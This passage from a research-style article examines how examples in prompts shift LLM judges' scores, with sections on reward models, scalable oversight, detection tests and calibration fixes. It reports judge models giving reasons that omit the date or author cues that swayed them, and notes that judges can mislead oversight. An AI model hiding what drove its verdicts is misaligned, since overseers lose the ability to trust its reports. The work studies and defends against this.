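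The effect of examples varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With the full criteria, two examples raised Llama 4's score from 0.48 to 0.74 but lowered the smaller Llama 3.2 3B's from 0.56 to 0.41. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the best score of any single model without examples, fell from 0.79 to 0.72.

The lack of an overall gain or loss does not contradict Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, in which a set of mostly-Yes examples greatly increased the acceptance rate. An F2 score can stay the same while the acceptance rate changes a lot. The two judges in the example above both score 0.83, although one includes 100 papers and the other only 40. To test for anchoring, researchers would need to compare how many papers the models include after all-relevant and all-irrelevant examples.

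A tendency to include more papers can also be useful in screening. Zabaleta and Lin combined the votes of several models and could make the combination more lenient by requiring fewer votes to include a paper. The most lenient version they selected missed no relevant abstracts in the test, but only 27.5% of the abstracts it included were relevant. A stricter version raised that share to 41% and still found at least 98% of the relevant abstracts. An example that makes a judge more lenient creates the same kind of trade-off, and a review team may accept more irrelevant papers in order to miss fewer relevant ones.

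### Examples with reasons

An example can also include the reason for its verdict. *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation*, by Stahl, Nehring and colleagues (2024), used examples of this kind for the ASAP essays, with reasons taken from the guidelines for human raters. One reason given is that an essay has only a few specific details and little elaboration, but is developed well enough for a 3. A mark alone doesn't show which features of the essay earned it. Stahl and colleagues also found that models scored essays better when they had to produce feedback along with the score, so it may help if the judge writes out its own reasons.

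Zabaleta and Lin measured how adding reasons to the examples affected models' screening of full papers. Each reason consisted of a quotation from the example paper and one sentence explaining the decision. Adding reasons raised the average F2 by 15%, from 0.551 to 0.633.

The results for individual models again give somewhat different averages, but they allow a comparison with prompts that contained no examples.

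| Examples in the prompt | Average F2 without reasons | Average F2 with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | – |
| Two | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Four | 0.64 | 0.78 |

With four examples, most of the gain from adding reasons came from three Llama models. They scored between 0.03 and 0.11 without reasons, finding hardly any of the relevant papers, and between 0.79 and 0.95 with them. Across the other 19 models, the average rose only from 0.73 to 0.76. With two examples, reasons improved the scores of 10 models and lowered those of 11. The reasons may have mainly kept a few models from failing, and done much less to improve the judgement of models that already worked.

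The test set also makes the scores hard to interpret. The papers had already passed the first screening, and 172 of the 200 labelled ones were relevant. A judge that included every paper would have had perfect recall and a precision of 86%, for an F2 of about 0.97. No model whose examples contained reasons scored higher than 0.957.

A judge could therefore improve its score simply by answering yes more often. The reasons may have encouraged this, because Zabaleta and Lin describe them as explanations of why a paper met the criteria for inclusion. A prompt with several such explanations contains many more words in favour of including papers than one with only the verdicts. If so, the gain would be an effect of anchoring, which raised the score because most of the papers in the set were relevant.

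If the reasons taught the models the criteria, the models should reject at least as many irrelevant papers as before, whereas a general bias toward answering yes would make them accept more. The labelled set contains only 28 irrelevant papers, so a convincing test of these explanations would need a larger collection.

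## What anchored judgments do to reward models and oversight

AI developers use some judges as reward models, which means they train other models to produce answers that the judge scores highly. If an example in the judge's prompt distorts its scores, training may favour the wrong answers. Judges also play a part in scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI work that people can't fully check themselves. In both uses, there are often no human scores to reveal a distortion.

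### One scored example on a reward benchmark

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested the effect of a single scored example on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They used 1,753 questions from five categories, including mathematics and safety, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 scored each answer separately from 1 to 10. It got a question right if the correct answer scored highest, but a tie for the highest score counted as an error.

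For each question, Lail and Markham drew another question and answer at random, had GPT-5.4 score that answer, and added the scored example to the prompt. They used the same example for all four answers to the question. Accuracy rose from 71.7% without an example to 73.8% with a poor answer as the example, and to 72.4% with either a good answer or one from another category. Each figure has a margin of about 2 points either way, so the differences between the kinds of example may be due to chance. When Lail and Markham averaged eight scores for every answer, accuracy was almost the same with a poor example (81.7%) as without one (81.5%).

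An example from the wrong category can't show what a good mathematics answer looks like, so the small gain probably comes from how the judge uses the scale. But the judge itself assigned the example's score, so the score carried no information about human standards and could at most make the judge more consistent across answers.

Ties may account for much of the result. Without an example, 20.4% of the questions ended in a tie, and breaking a tenth of those ties in favour of the correct answer would raise accuracy by 2 points. Averaging eight scores cut the ties to 4.5%, which left little for an example to improve. Ties could also explain why the poor example did slightly better than the good one. If scores move toward the example's score, a good example pushes more answers to the top of the scale, where they tie, and a poor one spreads them out. Lail and Markham suggest instead that a judge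 can distinguish an answer from a bad example more easily than it can match one to a good example.

A one-sentence criterion for each category worked better than any example. It raised accuracy to 74.7% with one score per answer and to 83.6% with eight. Adding the poor example to the criterion lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 82.6%, and from 81.5% to 79.2% for a smaller version of GPT-5.4, though these drops may be due to chance.

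The benchmark checks only which answer scores highest, so accuracy would have stayed the same if the example had raised all four scores by a point.

### Which shifts survive in training

A simple model helps to work out when a shift of this kind matters. Suppose the judge's score for an answer is

score = quality + b + w × likeness

where b is a constant set by the example, likeness measures from 0 to 1 how closely the answer resembles the example, and w is the weight that the judge gives to this resemblance. The constant corresponds to the label-prior account and the likeness term to similarity matching. This is a model, not a finding, and none of the experiments described here estimated b or w during training.

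Many reward models learn from pairs of answers, and only the difference between the two scores counts:

score A − score B = (quality A − quality B) + w × (likeness A − likeness B)

Some training methods generate a group of answers to the same prompt and reward each one by how far its score lies above or below the group's average. The constant b cancels here too, because the average contains the same constant. Picking the best of several answers is also unaffected, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change which is highest.

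The effect is different when answers must reach a pass mark. Suppose three answers have qualities of 6.0, 6.5 and 7.0, the pass mark is 7, and the example shifts every score equally, whether or not the answer resembles it. Without an example, only the best answer passes. If the example adds 0.5, two pass. If it adds 1, all three pass and earn the same reward, so training can no longer favour the best one. The same happens if the example subtracts 0.5, because all three fail. Developers use pass marks when they keep only high-scoring answers as training material, and a judge that answers Yes or No has a pass mark built in.

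The likeness term survives in every case. The table shows the same three answers with a weight of 2 and no constant.

| Answer | Quality | Likeness | Score | Distance from the average score | Distance from the average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.9 | 7.8 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 6.5 | 0.2 | 6.9 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| C | 7.0 | 0.1 | 7.2 | −0.1 | +0.5 |

The worst answer, A, ranks first, so training would make answers like A more common and answers like C slightly less common. A smaller weight does less damage, because A overtakes B only once w exceeds 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and overtakes C only once w exceeds 1.0/0.8, or 1.25. A mild preference for resemblance can therefore reorder answers of similar quality, but not answers that differ more.

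Training can also make the problem grow, because the answers change in response to the scores. In this model, raising an answer's likeness to the example from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 1.6 points to its score, the same as a 1.6-point improvement in quality. Likeness is probably much easier to raise if it consists of length or layout. The trained model can learn to imitate the example from the scores alone, without seeing it. A fixed example pushes the model in the same direction throughout training. If the developers draw a new example for every prompt, the scores would consistently reward only the features that most of the examples share.

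The constant cancels only if all the answers in a comparison share the same example. The teacher's two examples, marked 9 and 3, produced marks 0.6 points apart, more than the difference in quality between answers B and C. If the judge had seen one example with B and the other with C, it could have ranked them in the wrong order. The constant also fails to cancel at the end of the scale. If the maximum is 10, an example that adds 0.6 turns scores of 9.4 and 9.8 into two 10s.

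An average pull near zero, such as Yoshida found for GPT-4, doesn't make a judge safe for training, because the examples may still shift the scores of individual answers up or down. If two answers' scores shift by different amounts, the shifts don't cancel when the answers are compared.

### Tests on reward models that read examples

Some reward models are built to take examples as input, mostly because people want different things from an assistant. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict which of two answers a particular user would prefer in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. The prompt contained the user's earlier choices, showing both the chosen and the rejected answer for each. These models produce a number directly instead of writing a verdict.

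The experimenters then swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in the examples without changing the text, so that the prompt described a user with the opposite tastes. On average, only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed. The models didn't simply ignore the examples. On one dataset, examples raised accuracy from 48.4% to 97.1% for a Qwen model and from 49.6% to 99.8% for a Llama model.

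Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts in the text, such as the questions a user had asked before. The accuracies were measured on the training data, so the models may have learned to recognise users by their questions and recall what they liked. If so, the labels in the prompt were hardly necessary.

This seems to conflict with the jump in acceptance after Ahmad and colleagues' mostly-Yes examples. But each of Wang and colleagues' examples contains one chosen and one rejected answer, so neither verdict looks more common. Their models had also been trained on prompts of this kind, while Ahmad and colleagues used a general model.

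The result shows that an example's text can matter far more than its labels, but it doesn't confirm the likeness term. If the model had scored answers higher for resembling the chosen one, swapping the labels should have changed many more predictions. To give the labels more influence, Wang and colleagues used them to temporarily adjust some of the model's weights for each user. The adjustment adds a term for each chosen answer and subtracts one for each rejected answer, so swapping the labels reverses it. This method improved accuracy by up to 5.85 points over the best existing methods.

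*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen models as reward models whose only purpose is to score how well a text matches the personal style of one or a few example texts. For each example, the training data included a matching text and a non-matching one, and the model earned a reward when it scored the matching text higher. Some matching texts came from the same author, and others were copies of a text with up to six words replaced by synonyms.

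The model therefore learned, among other things, to give near-copies high scores. That does no harm if the aim is to identify a writer's style. But if a developer used the scores to train a writing assistant, the assistant could easily earn high scores by copying the example. The work shows that a judge can learn to score resemblance to a single example, but it doesn't show that ordinary judges do so without such training.

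*Relic* (2025) describes a reward model for Indian languages with little training data. It retrieves relevant questions and answers and places them as examples before the answer to be scored. If the retrieval depends only on the question, competing answers share the same examples, and any constant shift these cause in the scores cancels when the answers are compared. If the retrieval also depended on the answer, each answer's score would shift by its own amount, which would affect the comparison.

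None of these three projects trained a model against a judge with a fixed example and checked whether the model's answers came to resemble that example. The prediction that they would is based on the model described above and on the finding that classifiers can pick up superficial features from examples.

### Many verdicts with the same error

An organisation that oversees AI work with a judge will normally write one prompt and use it thousands of times. If the prompt contains an example, all of the verdicts share its influence. Suppose the example adds an error b to every score, and each score also has a random error of its own with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of an average of n scores for the same item is

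b² + σ²/n

With b = 0.6 and σ = 1, the typical error (the square root of this figure) is 1.17 points for one score and 0.63 for an average of 25. Averaging more scores brings the error closer to 0.6 but never below it. The average also becomes more stable, which may make it look reliable, but this stability reflects only the random part of the error. If the judge had seen a different random example each time, part of the shift would also have averaged out.

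Averaging eight scores helped GPT-5.4 so much on RewardBench 2 because it reduced random error, and a shift shared by all the scores doesn't lower the benchmark result. But in oversight, the level of the score often matters, for instance when a system releases any answer that scores above a threshold.

Adding other judges helps only if they react differently to the material they all see. When Yeadon and colleagues gave five models the same false solutions, the error of the models' average mark was about two and a half times what it was with no solution. The false solutions served as reference answers, but an example shown to every judge could cause a shared error in the same way.

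A second judge that can see the verdicts it reviews isn't an independent check. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' test, including the wrong label in the prompt roughly halved the share of errors that GPT-4.1 corrected.

### The choice of example as a form of influence

Whoever chooses the example can affect the outcome without changing the rubric or the pass mark. In Ahmad and colleagues' study, for instance, mostly-Yes examples doubled the number of wrong answers the judge accepted on one set of questions.

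This influence is hard to spot because an example with a fair score can still shift the verdicts, and an auditor who reads the prompt would find nothing false in it. A company that selects the examples for a test of its own model could therefore make the test more lenient, on purpose or by accident. This is an inference from experiments on language model judges, not a documented case.

Sometimes a model supplies the example. The judge in Lail and Markham's experiment scored its own example, and other researchers have had models write the example answers too. Any error the model makes can then affect every later verdict. If all the scores are shifted by the same amount, people can correct them by comparing some with human scores. But if the judge has also given higher scores to answers that resemble the example, no single correction restores the order of the answers.

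### Examples in current tests of judges

Some researchers hope to automate AI safety research, which would require judges that can recognise a good research idea. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using 92 pairs of research proposals. For each pair, a model had to predict which proposal an experienced safety researcher preferred. Other researchers would choose correctly an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and guessing would give 50%.

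They also tried adding examples to the prompt. The examples covered 30 research questions, each with three proposals and the researchers' scores, rankings and comments, so the judges saw far more than a single example. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for five of the models.

| Judge | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
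| Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
| Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |

Adding examples to the rubric helped GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 and hurt Opus 5. With only 92 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so most of these changes could be chance. The rubric also includes a well-known research project as one that would have deserved a 5, the highest score, so even the judges that received only the rubric saw one example with its verdict.

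The judges' written reasons are more informative than the percentages. Baig and colleagues found that judges with examples often used simple rules, such as checking which techniques a researcher tended to like. One judge counted it against a proposal that the researcher had given a 2 to another proposal with a similar structure. Such similarity matching is a sensible way to predict one person's scores but a poor way to recognise good research, since a new idea may resemble a bad one only on the surface. Baig and colleagues used only the rubric for their main results.

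Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, reached a similar decision in a different way. They compared several ways of grading essays, answers to biology questions, attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The simplest method gave the judge a rubric and no examples. A more elaborate one used DSPy, software that automatically searches for a better prompt and can add scored examples to it. GPT-4.1 wrote the example answers to fit a target score, a second model checked the scores, and a human expert reviewed them.

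The optimised prompts produced larger errors than the plain rubric in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, though in four of these the difference was tiny. In the largest increases, GPT-4.1's average error on responses to harmful requests rose from about 10% of the scale to 47%, and GPT-4o's on essays rose from 12% to 33%. Dev and colleagues suspect that the prompts fitted the synthetic answers too closely. The software also rewrote the instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the examples.

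The results for the DNA tasks look like an extreme case of shared error. With the plain rubric, four of the models had different errors, between 3.8% and 6.0% of the scale. With the optimised prompts, all four had an error of exactly 18.8%, and their other test statistics were also identical. A likely explanation is that the four models gave the same scores, perhaps a single score for every item. Someone who compared them would have found perfect agreement, although all four had become much less accurate.

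### Reasons that leave out the cue

*The Silent Judge*, a study that labelled texts with dates and authors, suggests that people overseeing a judge will often fail to notice an undue influence by reading its reasons. The study's two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a brief reason for each verdict.

The dates shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, so at least 30 of its 100 verdicts must have depended on them. Gemini chose the first of two short stories 83% of the time when the prompt attributed it to a person and the other to a language model, and 61% when the attributions were reversed. In their reasons, the judges wrote about qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, and neither mentioned a date or an author in any condition.

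The prompts asked for only a short explanation, and most verdicts would have been the same without the date labels. But at least 30 verdicts did depend on the labels, and if the judges' explanations had reflected what influenced their verdicts, some of those explanations should have mentioned the dates.

These cues were labels on the texts being judged, not worked examples. Judges also don't always hide such influences. One judge in Brown and colleagues' experiment wrote that it was deferring to the expert, and the judges in *TASTE* referred freely to their examples. In both cases, the prompt presented the material as evidence. A judge may be more likely to mention material its prompt presents as relevant than material that looks like a source of bias. An ordinary grading prompt presents an example as an illustration of the standard, which falls somewhere between those two kinds of material.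 How often judges would mention the effect of such an example is unknown.

A judge model's plausible reason for its verdict isn't good evidence that the example had no effect. Replacing the example and comparing the verdicts is a more direct test because it doesn't depend on the judge's explanation.

### Standards that are hard to write down

Although a written criterion often works better, examples may still be worth these risks when a standard is difficult to put in writing, especially where competent people disagree. In *PersonaJudge*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples can convey one particular person's standard. They had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option. Afterwards, the annotators watched replays of their work and explained their reasoning aloud.

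A model then received some of one annotator's verdicts and predicted that annotator's verdicts on 60 other pairs. With eight examples and the spoken reasons, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.1% for harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% for helpfulness. Records of what the annotators clicked on and for how long generally made the predictions worse.

This is better evidence of calibration than most comparisons between prompts with and without examples, because the experimenters also tested the model with the same number of examples, in the same format, from other annotators. Averaged over all settings, accuracy was 2.8 points higher for harmlessness and 4.4 points higher for helpfulness when the examples came from the right annotator. The mere presence of examples can't explain this gap. The proportion of neutral verdicts in the larger sets can't explain it either, because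 the experimenters balanced neutral verdicts against preferences whenever they used more than one example.

The gain was still modest. Always predicting an annotator's most frequent verdict would have done about as well as the average setting. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the model predicted the verdict correctly about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three options and 0% for always following the majority.

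The number of examples also mattered, as the averages over all models and kinds of example show.

| Examples in the prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| One | 44.4% | 49.1% |
| Two | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Four | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| Eight | 50.3% | 51.9% |

The model did slightly worse with one example than with none, though four were enough for nearly all of the gain. The drop may be partly due to the averages including the prompts with click records. A single example also can't be balanced, so it may have pushed the model toward the example's verdict while revealing little about the annotator. He and colleagues drew the examples only once for each annotator and setting, so they couldn't measure how much the results depended on which example was drawn.

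## Methods for detecting and correcting the shift

Users can check whether a judge's example affects its scores by replacing the example and having the judge score the same work again. The result also helps them choose a correction, because some corrections can fix only the scale of the scores, while others can also change the ranking of the answers.

### The swap test

The physics teacher could run the test as follows:

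1. Collect a few dozen student answers that people have already marked.
2. Have the model mark them twice without an example. Any difference between these two runs is random variation.
3. Have the model mark them after a high example and again after a low one, both with marks that people gave them.
4. Repeat step 3 with other high and low examples.
5. Compare the average marks, the pass rates and the order of the answers between runs, and compare each run with the human marks.

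| Result | Likely cause | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The averages differ, but the order stays the same | The example shifts all marks | A new prompt, or a correction after scoring |
| The order changes more than it does between identical runs | The example affects some answers more than others | A new prompt |
| Nothing changes, but the marks are far from the human ones | The judge itself is too harsh or too lenient | A correction after scoring |

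A test based only on correlations would miss the first and third cases. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for a Brazilian school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1000. The judges' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest judge's average score was 219 points below the most lenient judge's.

The same study suggests how many answers a swap test needs. Sunkavalli had the old and new versions of a model mark the same essays to check whether they marked differently. A swap test has the same design but compares two examples instead of two versions. With 20 essays, a paired t-test had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version changes, which shifted scores by 45 to 133 points. The fifth change, of 19 points, required about 100 essays.

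### How many examples to draw

The number of examples is usually a bigger problem than the number of answers. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment with single examples, acceptance rates had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between draws. The average over five draws therefore has a standard error of

6.8 / √5 ≈ 3.0 points

The average effect of adding an example was 5.9 points, less than twice this error. To have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of draws must be at least

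((1.96 + 0.84) × 6.8 / 5.9)² ≈ 10.4

or 11 in practice. This is a normal approximation, and a t-test would need about 13. Ahmad and colleagues recommend at least four draws, but by the same formula, four would reliably detect only effects of about 9.5 points or more.

Comparing two kinds of example takes more draws, because both averages are uncertain. Detecting the 5-point difference between Yes and No examples would take nearly 30 examples of each kind. These are rough figures, and a test on fixed answers might find less variation.

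Changing only the example's score and keeping its text fixed would require fewer draws, but it would not show how much the model's judgments differ when it is given one fairly scored example instead of another.

### Balanced examples and several draws

The simplest change to a prompt is to balance the verdicts in its examples. Balancing kept the acceptance rate of Ahmad and colleagues' judge close to the human rate, but agreement on individual answers remained poor, with a kappa between 0.17 and 0.36 across their prompts.

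The remedy requires at least two examples, and the order of even a balanced pair can bias the model. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, the smallest GPT-3 model classified film reviews with 88.5% accuracy when the negative example came before the positive one. When they reversed the order, accuracy fell to 51.3%.

Another option is to run the judge several times, each time with a different example, and average the results. If the examples are drawn independently, averaging four runs halves the standard deviation from 6.8 to 3.4 points. Every answer should go through the same four prompts, or differences between examples could change the ranking. Averaging doesn't remove a shift that all the examples share, and Ahmad and colleagues did not test whether averaged results agree more closely with human judgments.

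### Examples near the boundary between grades

GUIDE, a method from Chu and colleagues, searches for sets of 4 to 16 graded answers that make a judge accurate on a validation sample. It favours sets with many boundary pairs, which are similar answers with different grades. GPT-4o mini judged the answers and wrote the explanations for the examples.

The table shows the share of correct grades on three collections: physics answers by school students, chemistry answers, and answers by teachers about how to teach mathematics.

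| Choice of examples | Physics | Chemistry | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples supplied with the task, if any | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Answers most similar to the one being judged | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Search for accuracy alone (BRIDGE) | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Search that favours boundary pairs (GUIDE) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

BRIDGE, an earlier method that doesn't look for boundary pairs, achieves more than half of GUIDE's gain over the supplied examples. The rest may be partly due to chance, since each chemistry task had only about 35 test answers and each teaching task about 47. Chu and colleagues also report that GUIDE reduced the error rate in physics from BRIDGE's 19% to 8%. But BRIDGE's accuracy of 0.90 implies an error rate of 10%, because the physics grades were either "met" or "not met".

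The search requires graded answers for each task and costs about $5 to $8 per question. Chu and colleagues did not run a swap test, so we don't know how much the judge's grades would change with a different set of examples. A set that performs well on average could still make the judge somewhat too generous.

### Written criteria and separate prompts

Replacing the example with a written criterion removes the example's influence completely. In Lail and Markham's test of GPT-5.4, a one-sentence criterion also improved accuracy more than any example did. But criteria can't remove a judge's own tendency to score harshly, and the order of the score options in a rubric can also bias the scores.

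Earlier scores are even easier to remove. If an earlier score is uninformative, leaving it out works more reliably than adding a warning or asking for step-by-step reasoning. If it is useful, the judge can score the item without seeing the earlier score, and a program can then average the two using a fixed weight that the user chooses. This keeps the judge's score independent of the earlier one.

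When a judge scores several aspects of an essay in one reply, its earlier scores can influence its later ones. Sunkavalli measured the resulting halo effect, which is the correlation between scores that the essay's quality doesn't explain. Asking for each score in a separate prompt reduced the median of this correlation across six inexpensive models from 0.31 to 0.16, and lowered it in five of them. Similarly, marking each answer in its own prompt addresses threshold priming more directly than personality prompts do, but it costs more.

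### Contextual calibration of a Yes-or-No judge

If a judge's output probabilities are available, a program can correct them without changing the prompt. Zhao and colleagues' contextual calibration builds on their test with the empty input "N/A". It divides the probability of each verdict by the probability that verdict received for the empty input:

corrected score for Yes = p(Yes) / p₀(Yes)

corrected score for No = p(No) / p₀(No)

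Here p is the probability for the real item and p₀ is the probability for the empty one. The final verdict is the one with the higher corrected score.

Suppose that after a Yes example, a judge assigns Yes a probability of 70% for the empty input and 60% for a student's answer. The corrected scores for the answer are 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86 for Yes and 0.40 / 0.30 = 1.33 for No, so the verdict changes from Yes to No. The method raises the threshold for Yes from 50% to 70%.

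With one example in the prompt, this method raised accuracy on the 14-topic task from 25.9% to 61.6% for the smallest GPT-3 model and from 79.3% to 85.3% for the largest. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on classifying texts and extracting facts, but not on judging answers. An input without content is harder to find for a judge, because a good judge should reject "N/A" as an answer. If the method treats that rejection as a bias toward No, it will make the judge too lenient.

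Leaving both the reference answer and the student's answer empty causes the opposite problem, because the two then match. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of failure on a task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Contextual calibration, with "N/A" in place of both texts, lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two PaLM 2 models from 81.2% to 56.9%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model treated the two "N/A"s as a match. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) proposes using random words from the unlabelled texts instead. That method reached 65.6% on the same task, better than "N/A" but still worse than no correction.

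### Batch calibration

Zhou and colleagues avoid empty inputs altogether. Their method runs the model on a batch of real items and subtracts each label's average score over the batch. For a Yes-or-No judge, this amounts to

corrected margin = margin of the item − average margin of the batch

About ten unlabelled items were enough for batch calibration to estimate the average well. With one example per class in the prompt, batch calibration raised the smaller PaLM 2 model's average accuracy on 13 classification tasks from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4%. For the larger model, batch calibration raised accuracy from 75.2% to 81.1%, and contextual calibration raised it to 77.8%.

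Batch calibration would remove a constant shift caused by an example. In the earlier illustration of the label-prior model, where the acceptance rate ranged from 21% to 88% depending on the example, the judge would accept 50% of the items whichever example it saw. But it would also accept only 50% in a class where nearly every answer was right, because the method treats any surplus of Yes verdicts as bias.

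A user could avoid this by running the judge on the same items with and without the example, and subtracting only the change in the average margin. The acceptance rate would then stay close to its zero-shot level, and the judge would keep any improvement in its ranking of the items. Zhou and colleagues instead use labelled items to decide how much of the average to subtract. This raised the smaller model's average accuracy by a further point.

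Batch calibration was tested on text and image classification, not on judges. Ahmad and colleagues recommend this family of methods for their judge but leave testing it to future work. *CalibraEval* (2024) corrects judges' probabilities, but for selection bias, the tendency to favour an option because of its position or label.

From Ahmad and colleagues' results, we can estimate how much a perfect correction would help. If a correction lowered the acceptance rate after the mostly-Yes examples to the human rate, without changing how well the judge tells good answers from bad, the judge would make about 67 errors on the 200 NExT-QA answers instead of 73. Kappa would rise from 0.20 to about 0.32. The video model's reported accuracy would be right, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections would be equally common, but about a third of the individual verdicts would still be wrong.

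### Mapping the judge's scores to human ones

Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, so *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) corrects the judge's final verdicts. The paper describes its method as a linear mapping, but with the settings used, it works almost exactly like a lookup table. For each label the judge can give, the method finds the items in a human-labelled sample that the judge gave that label. It then replaces the judge's label with the one people most often gave those items.

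They tested Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B on 29 tasks, using up to 100 human-labelled items per task. They report that agreement with people improved by 142% on average, but this figure averages relative changes, so tasks where agreement started close to zero dominate it. For Claude, two tasks account for almost nine-tenths of the average improvement. Its mean accuracy across all tasks rose from about 52% to 63%.

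Part of the gain probably comes from choosing the most common human label. On the fluency of summaries, the three models' accuracies were between 3% and 5% before the correction and almost identical afterwards, at 79.7%, 79.7% and 80.2%. That would happen if the table turned nearly every verdict into the most common label. The judge would then no longer distinguish fluent summaries from clumsy ones, despite its high accuracy.

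The study also compares using labelled items outside the prompt with putting examples inside it. Adding one example per label to the prompt raised or lowered average agreement by only about 1%, depending on the model. The table used more human labels, which gave it an advantage, although on one medical task it already worked well with one or two labels per category.

### The essay audit

Sunkavalli tested a simpler correction, which adds the average difference between human and judge scores to every new score. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) on essays not used to calculate the correction, averaged over the 12 judges.

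| Correction | Human-scored essays used | Error out of 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Linear rescaling | 100 | 154 |

The benefit levels off for a simple reason. Let F be the error that would remain if the average difference were known exactly. An estimate from n essays adds some error of its own, so the expected squared error is

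F² × (1 + 1/n)

With F = 159, this gives errors of 167, 162 and 160 for 10, 30 and 100 essays, which matches the results. Thirty essays are therefore nearly as good as a thousand, but no number of essays can bring this method's error below 159. Some of the remaining error may lie in the human scores, which came from online practice platforms.

The correction matters most for decisions. With a pass mark of 600, one of the harshest judges failed 56% of all essays even though people had passed them. After a correction based on 100 essays, this share fell to 10%, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the judge was still wrong about 26% of the essays. Sunkavalli registered the main study in advance but added these tests later and describes them as exploratory.

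All the judges received the same rubric, so the correction adjusted for their own severity, not for a shift caused by an example. It would also work for such a shift if the judge scored the human-scored essays with the example in its prompt. Changing either the example or the rubric would mean repeating the correction. The rubric matters because asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones moved the judges' severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) lists finding a single correction that works across tasks or rubrics as an open problem.

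More flexible corrections need more data. In Sunkavalli's test, matching the whole distribution of scores produced an error of 178, which was worse than correcting by the average difference. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear correction with one that can reshape the distribution freely. With 100 human-scored items, the linear correction reproduced the distribution of human scores better and was about equally accurate on individual items. With 1,500 items, the flexible correction was better on every measure.

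### Why rescaling can't repair the order

Adding a constant and stretching the scale are both monotone corrections, which means that a higher score never becomes lower than one that was below it. So is isotonic calibration, which *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) applies to each judge's scores. In symbols, if the judge gives A a higher score than B, then a monotone correction f gives

f(score of A) ≥ f(score of B)

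If the judge has scored a worse answer above a better one, a monotone correction f can at most make the two scores equal. In the opening example of five essays, such a correction can fully repair the harsh judge's marks. For the judge that returned the marks in reverse order, the best monotone correction gives every essay the average mark of 16. This halves the mean absolute error from 4.8 to 2.4 but removes all distinctions between the essays.

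A monotone correction can therefore undo a general shift caused by an example, but not a preference for answers that resemble the example. The lookup table need not be monotone, since it could turn a judge's 4 into a 3 and its 3 into a 4, but it still applies the same correction to all answers with the same score. Identifying which of them received that score because they resemble the example would require information about the answers themselves.

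### Correcting only the acceptance rate

Sometimes only the total matters, such as the percentage of a model's answers that are right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct this percentage with the help of a human-labelled sample and calculate a confidence interval for it. The standard formula for such a correction is

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

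Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects.

In Ahmad and colleagues' data, the formula's estimate depends heavily on the judge. With the mostly-No examples, the judge accepted 57.4% of the answers in the full NExT-QA test set, which the formula corrects to about 55%. With the mostly-Yes examples, it accepted 82.2%, which the formula corrects to about 35%. People accepted 56.5% of the answers in the smaller labelled sample, so the 35% estimate is almost certainly far too low.

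The cause is the denominator, which is only 0.18 for the mostly-Yes examples because the judge accepted most bad answers as well as good ones. Dividing by 0.18 makes any difference between the labelled sample and the test set more than five times as large. A confidence interval would show this uncertainty but couldn't remove it.

### Bias-bounded evaluation

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a method that comes with a mathematical guarantee and needs no human scores. It first measures how far a judge's scores move after changes that shouldn't matter, such as new formatting. Let Δ be the typical size of this movement, calculated over the whole list of scores. The method then adjusts the scores so that a random change of the same kind moves the list by more than a chosen limit τ with a probability of at most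 δ. This requires

τ > Δ × √(2/δ)

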